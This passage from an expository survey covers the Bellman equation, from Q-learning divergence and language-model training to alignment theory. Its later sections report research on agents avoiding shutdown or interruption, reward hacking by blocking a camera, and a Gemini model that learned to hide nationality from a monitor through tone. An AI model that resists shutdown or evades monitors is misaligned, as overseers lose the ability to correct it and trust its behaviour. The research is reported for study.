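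In the worst case, the estimates grow without limit. Suppose a function with one parameter, w, gives a state the value w and its successor the value 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8, and an update with α = 0.1 raises w to 1.08. The update also raises the successor's value, and therefore the next target. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200.

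This happens only if the data contain the first state without the second. An agent following the policy would go on to the second state, where the process ends with no reward, and the update there would multiply w by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth. Storing the two states' values in separate table entries would also prevent the divergence, as would using complete observed returns in place of 2w. Sutton and Barto call the combination of fitted functions, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". This is awkward because large problems require fitted functions, and learning from old data is the main attraction of Q-learning.

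### Backgammon, Atari and AlphaZero

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was the first striking success. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, so Tesauro trained a neural network to predict the outcome from the position. The program played against itself, choosing the moves that led to the best predictions, and adjusted each prediction towards the ones that followed. The first version was given only the rules, and after 300,000 games it matched the best existing programs. Version 2.1, which had hand-designed features and 80 hidden units, trained on 1.5 million games and lost to a grandmaster by one point over 40 games. TD-Gammon used fitted functions and bootstrapping, but it learned from its own current play and so avoided off-policy learning, the third part of the triad. The dice also provided exploration, which the learner has to supply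 itself in most problems.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, used all three. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They trained a separate network on the screen images and score of each of 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings for all of them. Each network trained on 50 million frames, about 38 days of play. DQN outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

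Two techniques helped keep the estimates stable. DQN stored a million recent transitions and trained on random samples of them, which were less correlated than consecutive frames. It also computed its targets from a copy of the network that it refreshed only every 10,000 updates. The targets stayed fixed between refreshes, so training resembled a series of approximate sweeps of value iteration. Neither technique guarantees convergence, and exploration remained a problem. DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires a long series of correct actions before the first reward.

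AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in full in 2018, returned to planning with known rules. Its network estimates the outcome from a position and suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. In training, the program ran 800 simulations per move, and the network learned to match the search's move choices and predict the final result of the game. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

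Seohong Park notes in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that AlphaZero did not use temporal-difference learning. It trained its value function on the final results of games rather than on later value estimates. Dimitri Bertsekas, in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022), nevertheless interprets its play as a step towards solving the Bellman equation. In his account, looking ahead with an approximate value function and taking the best action amounts to one step of Newton's method, which solves a nonlinear equation by repeatedly solving a linear one. Here, the linear equation gives the value of the policy chosen by looking ahead.

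The two-state example shows how large such a step can be. After two sweeps of value iteration, the estimates are 1.9 and 3.8, but looking one step ahead from them already selects "move", the policy whose true values are 18 and 20. This explains how a search can play much better than the network it relies on. Park's observation is consistent with this because it concerns how the program learns its values, while Bertsekas is describing how the program uses them. A poor enough starting estimate can still lead to a bad policy, as the single constant of 15 did in the same example.

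### Long horizons

Park's observation is part of a broader argument that one-step Q-learning works badly when a task needs many decisions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four simulated robotics tasks, including moving eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. The programs learned from fixed collections of up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. None of four standard methods solved every task, and all four methods failed completely on the cube task. Networks up to 35 times larger improved some results but did not solve the problem.

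To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues used a "combination lock", a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the truth, with larger errors further from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock grew longer.

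*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) calculates how errors in value estimates accumulate over many steps. Without discounting, the error in a state's value is the mismatch between its estimate and its target, plus the error in the next state's value. The error at the start is therefore the sum of all the mismatches along the way. If the typical mismatch is 0.1 and the mismatches are independent with an average of zero, the typical error over 4,096 steps is 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4. If the mismatches all have the same sign, as overestimation from taking the maximum tends to make them, the error is about 410. A small training error is therefore weak evidence that the values are right.

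Bootstrapping every 64 steps instead of every step shortens the chain from 4,096 links to 64, but the target then includes the consequences of the recorded actions, good or bad. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several sampled alternatives. Their method outperformed both one-step and fixed multi-step targets on long robotics tasks, even though most of its targets covered only one or a few steps.

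*RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) describes a larger change for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. The method estimates the distance from start to goal by combining two shorter distances through a point in between. Halving a 4,096-step path down to single steps takes about 12 levels. In one comparison, the method matched temporal-difference learning with the best fixed number of steps on every task, without tuning that number. It assumes deterministic transitions and has not yet been extended to general rewards. Although Park presents it as an alternative to temporal-difference learning, it still rests on Bellman's principle, since each part of a shortest path must itself be a shortest path.

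These experiments are good evidence that the number of bootstrapped steps is a serious obstacle, especially since reducing it helped when using larger networks did not. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not prove that one-step learning must fail, and none of their own methods mastered all four tasks.

### Training language models

Training language models to reason, the largest current use of reinforcement learning, mostly does not involve Q-learning. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the current state with that token added. The reward usually comes at the end, when a program checks the answer, and there is no discounting. The process is an MDP because the state contains the entire history.

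The standard methods are *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly. The model generates responses, and training makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), this expectation comes from a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the value function. *Le Critique* (2026) describes such critics as standard in earlier language-model training, before the field moved to methods that avoid having to maintain one.

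Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same score. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that training with GRPO, using 16 responses per question, raised the R1-Zero model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

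GRPO keeps the MDP and the aim of maximising expected total reward, but it does not try to solve the Bellman equation. It estimates the value of one state, the bare prompt, under the current policy by averaging the rewards of a group of complete responses. It never relates the value of one state to the value of the next. This method is practical because a language model can generate fresh responses quickly. Park points out that a robot would need months to collect as many samples, which is why he still considers off-policy learning important.

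The disadvantage is that a good step in a failed response receives the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. A critic can distinguish them if its estimates are good. *VAPO* (Yue et al., 2025) explains why they often aren't. PPO commonly reduces the weight of later information by a factor of 0.95 per token, so the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier, and the critic learns almost entirely from its own biased estimates. VAPO trains the critic on the observed final reward instead, and sets the policy's factor according to the length of the response. It scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for plain PPO and about 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Plain PPO also has a critic, so most of its 55-point gap with VAPO reflects how the system was trained rather than whether it had one.

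Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *S3AC*. On a 397-billion-parameter model, their critic-based method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, against 85.1 for an improved GRPO. With only one response per prompt, their 35-billion-parameter model reached 80.9 on seven benchmarks, while two methods without critics peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then deteriorated. Using single responses matters for long agent tasks because a group of responses isn't complete until the slowest one finishes, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises. But the critic needs careful preparation. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced that paper's method without its pretrained value model and found that it lagged well behind GRPO early in training.

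These critics restore the value function but only part of Bellman's method. Both Shen et al. and Yue et al. fit the critic to final rewards. They bootstrap only when they use the critic's estimates to score individual tokens.

In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) return to using the Bellman equation directly, without a critic. Their objective penalises moving away from the original model, which replaces the hard maximum in the equation with a smooth one. The scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens can then serve as Q-values. For each token, the equation requires the Q-value to equal the sum of the reward, a term for the original model and the value of the next state. Adding up the differences between the two sides along a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves one error for the whole response. Training minimises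 the square of this error.

Minimising squared mismatches is normally risky when transitions are random. If the next value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct estimate of 5 is off by 5 every time, giving a squared error of 25. Correcting for this requires two independently sampled next states from the same state and action. In text generation, the current text and the chosen token determine the next state, so the problem disappears.

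With four responses per prompt, the method scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME using a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. With one response, it scored 24.1%, slightly below PPO's 25.4%, but used a third less memory. *VIMPO* (2026) develops a similar objective that uses a group of responses to estimate the prompt's value and sets the value at the end to zero. Yuan and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so their results show that solving for Bellman consistency can compete with GRPO at that scale, but don't show whether it would keep its advantage in the largest models.

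## The equation as a model of an agent in alignment theory

In the methods described so far, a person supplies the reward and a computer looks for a good policy. Researchers in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, also use the Bellman equation as a model of an agent. In this model, an agent is anything that follows an optimal policy for some reward. Researchers can then prove results about an agent without knowing how it works inside, but the results apply to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles the model.

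### Which rewards explain a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the usual calculation by assuming that a given policy was optimal and finding which rewards would make it so. Those rewards must satisfy a set of inequalities derived from the Bellman equation, because a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would raise that state's value.

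In the two-state example, suppose an observer sees the agent move from state 1 to state 2, and knows that γ = 0.9 but not what the rewards are. Let staying in state 1 pay x, moving pay y, and each step in state 2 pay z. State 2 is then worth 10z, so moving is worth y + 9z. Staying once and then moving is worth x + 0.9(y + 9z). Moving is at least as good exactly when

x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z

The true rewards of 1, 0 and 2 satisfy this, since 1 ≤ 1.8, and so do three zeros. Zero reward satisfies it in any environment and for any policy, because every policy is then worth 0 and is therefore optimal.

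To choose among the rewards that qualify, Ng and Russell looked for one that also separates good policies clearly from bad ones, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. One of their criteria is that the value of the observed action should exceed that of the next best action by as much as possible, within limits on the size of the rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives x = −1, y = 1 and z = 1 in the example. The observer would conclude that the agent dislikes staying in state 1, although the true reward for staying is 1. The mistake makes no difference until the environment changes. If state 2 closed and the agent could switch itself off for a reward of 0, an agent with the true reward would stay in state 1, but one with the inferred reward would switch itself off.

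People also make mistakes, which the method doesn't allow for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an observer who doesn't know how rational someone is can explain the same behaviour with almost any reward. The agent may move because it likes state 2 and chooses well, or because it hates state 2 and chooses badly. Preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough to identify the right reward, so the observer has to make assumptions about people's errors that can't be inferred from their behaviour alone.

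### Power and shutdown

If the reward is unknown, one can still ask what most rewards would lead an agent to do. Some researchers had long suspected that capable agents would seek power whatever their goals, while others thought that this idea merely projected human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tested the suspicion mathematically. They defined the power of a state as its optimal value averaged over many possible reward functions, with two adjustments:

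Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot has two actions. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, where it can choose among three other states that it can never leave. The rewards of these four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, and γ is so close to 1 that the extra step at the junction hardly matters. The optimal policy then goes to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average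 of the largest of three draws.

When the discount factor γ is close to 0, the robot chooses based only on the next state, so it compares shutdown with the junction itself and avoids shutdown only half the time.

The theorems don't require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18. The general proof relies on the same symmetry. Whenever a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another end state produces one that favours the other state. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set of options as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them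 don't resemble the game's score. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

However, counting reward functions does not show how likely a designer is to choose one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a reward function that doesn't lead to bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller merges the three end states beyond the junction, the share of reward functions for which the agent avoids shutdown falls from three quarters to a half.

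Another objection is that a trained system need not follow an optimal policy for anything. Turner himself came to hold this view. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, which does not by itself give the system the goal of getting reward. In 2023 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, because it might mislead people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

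But the argument doesn't need optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends it to any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. A robot that always chose the worst of the four end states would also avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases. This is a good reply to the objection about optimality but not to the one about counting, because it doesn't establish which goals training tends to produce. The theorems show that avoiding shutdown requires no human-like instinct for survival, but they don't give the probability that a particular trained system will resist shutdown.

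### Learning through interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruption if its operators sometimes stop it during training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines which learning rules have this effect. It treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, not as a state of the environment.

In their example, γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent stays where it is, while action a gives 1 and leads to a second state. There, a gives 1 again, but an operator sometimes interrupts by forcing the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and always choosing b in the first state is worth 1.8, so a is better. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in the second state, starting with a yields 1, then at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the next step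 and at most 0.5 from all later steps, for a total of at most 1.75. An agent that maximised the reward it actually received would therefore choose b and never enter the state where the operator can interrupt it.

SARSA learns to do this because its update treats a forced action like any other, so its estimate for a in the first state falls to 1.75 or less. Q-learning's update uses the maximum instead, so a forced b changes only the estimate for b in the second state, and the target for a in the first state remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The Q-learning agent keeps choosing a as if no one would interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong fix SARSA with a small change to the update, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one.

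Q-learning's usual conditions for convergence still apply. The agent must still explore enough, so the probability that an interruption takes effect must approach 1 slowly. If the agent uses a fitted function instead of a table to estimate values, interruptions also add to the off-policy data that can make the estimates diverge.

More importantly, the result holds only if the interruption works through the agent's actions. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that people switch off and carry indoors whenever it rains. If the learner treats this as part of the environment, Q-learning assigns a lower value to going outside, which gives the robot more reason to stay in. The result therefore doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorems, in which shutdown is a state like any other. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods can be made safe in the same way. That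 question matters more now that language models are trained with policy-gradient methods, which belong to this family.

### Replacing future value with approval

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, each harmless on its own. Suppose an agent must push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects that the box has gone in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and be rewarded twice. Blocking the camera earns no reward itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the agent to do it by using the Bellman equation to credit the earlier action with the later reward.

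Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action with the largest

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where A(s,a) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Approval takes the place of the discounted expected value of the next state. If it happened to equal the true optimal value, the agent would be solving the Bellman equation and its policy would be optimal. If it equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, by the same argument that makes each round of policy iteration an improvement. But if the overseer sees no point in blocking the camera, the agent gains nothing by doing so, however much reward would follow.

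Farquhar and colleagues tested this on loan decisions with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow gave the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time, so the model could earn more reward by conveying nationality without the monitor detecting it. The researchers trained the model five times with ordinary reinforcement learning and five times with MONA, using the same rewards. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the reward for the decision back to the rewriting step.

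The ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet their monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents' performance did not change, and they scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid it, so the monitor probably did not cause this behaviour.

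MONA agents almost always collect less measured reward, but this doesn't always mean they perform worse. In a programming experiment, they scored lower on tests they had written themselves but higher on tests they had not seen. MONA can still sacrifice real performance, because an overseer can't approve of a brilliant move that no human understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

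The protection works only if approval does not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, which made the approval an estimated value function. The agent learned to influence the copy, and reward hacking returned.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined a more practical kind of approval, a classifier trained to predict whether an action will lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack. In the original data for the camera task, agents hacked in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. With MONA they never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned classifier, the agent also never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and notes that an agent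 that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. So it remains unknown whether learned approval is safe once the agent becomes competent.

### When the environment responds to the policy

All these results assume that the environment responds only to what the agent does, but it may also respond to what the agent would do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driverless cars. If other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of them more often, so careful driving has a drawback that would not show up in an experiment with a few anonymous cars.

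The name comes from Newcomb's problem. Someone may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one that certainly contains money. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expects the person to leave the other. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which takes the opaque box alone with probability p. On average, that action pays 10p and taking both boxes pays 5 + 10p. Taking both is therefore always worth 5 more for a given policy. But the policy as a whole earns

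p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy earns 10, while a learner that compares Q-values moves towards taking both boxes and ends up with 5.

The Bellman equation fails at the best policy, where the two Q-values are 10 and 15. Their maximum is 15, but the policy is worth only 10. Bellman's principle requires that the agent be able to switch to a better continuation without changing anything else, but here changing the action also changes the contents of the box. Adding the policy to the state doesn't help, because the policy is what the agent is trying to choose. One could treat the choice of p as a single decision and maximise 5 + 5p directly, but this means searching through whole policies, which Bellman's method was supposed to replace.

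Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner with accurate estimates settles on a policy, every action that policy takes must be the best one given the policy itself. Some learners never settle, as in a problem called Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which of two cities a person will choose and goes there. The best policy is to choose at random with equal probabilities. A learner that usually takes the action with the higher Q-value can't converge to that policy, because whichever city it favours soon looks worse than the other.

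They don't regard this as a reason to abandon value-based learning. Most real environments respond mainly to the agent's actions. Some problems do respond to its policy, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, but certain value-based learners still find the best policy in some of these. Another possibility is to learn the value of entire policies, though nobody yet knows how practical that would be in large problems.

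### An agent inside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made a broader objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An MDP treats the agent as separate from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it can't store a complete model of it, and the world can damage or rewrite the agent's memory and its record of reward. The maximum in the Bellman equation also requires a value for every action, including those the agent will not take. An agent that could predict its choice from its own program would have to work out what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

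One reply is that every model leaves something out, and a modeller can add the parts of the agent that matter, as the results above do with an off switch and a camera. This works for dangers that someone has thought of, but it does not explain how an agent should reason about a world too large for it to model. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses both that problem and Newcomb's problem. Its agent does not need the true environment to be among its hypotheses, and it plans for the lowest expected reward that its beliefs allow. The implementation so far covers only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, so it is an early answer to the objection.

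### Goals that no reward expresses

Even in an ordinary MDP, some goals do not correspond to any reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a reward that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state can make a chosen set of policies, and no others, optimal.

Suppose there are two states with the same two actions in each, and the designer wants the agent to choose a different action in each state but doesn't care which goes where. If "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" are both optimal, then both actions must maximise value in both states. Any policy that always picks a value-maximising action is optimal, so "1 then 1" and "2 then 2" are optimal as well, and no reward can exclude them. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

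Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a reward if one exists and reports when none does. The designer has to know the environment to use it, because a goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

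*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. For the robot on the grid, adding its previous direction to the state removes the limit, because the reward can then be 1 whenever the robot repeats a direction. Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on longer histories bring back the curse of dimensionality.

History does not help when the goal concerns situations that never occur in the same run. Suppose a lender wants a program to accept both of two similar applicants or reject both, and each run involves only one of them. If a single reward makes both policies optimal, accepting and rejecting are equally good for each applicant, so accepting one and rejecting the other is also optimal. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any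 set of deterministic policies, including this one. However, an agent with several rewards has no single number to maximise, and the Bellman equation in its usual form does not determine what it should do.
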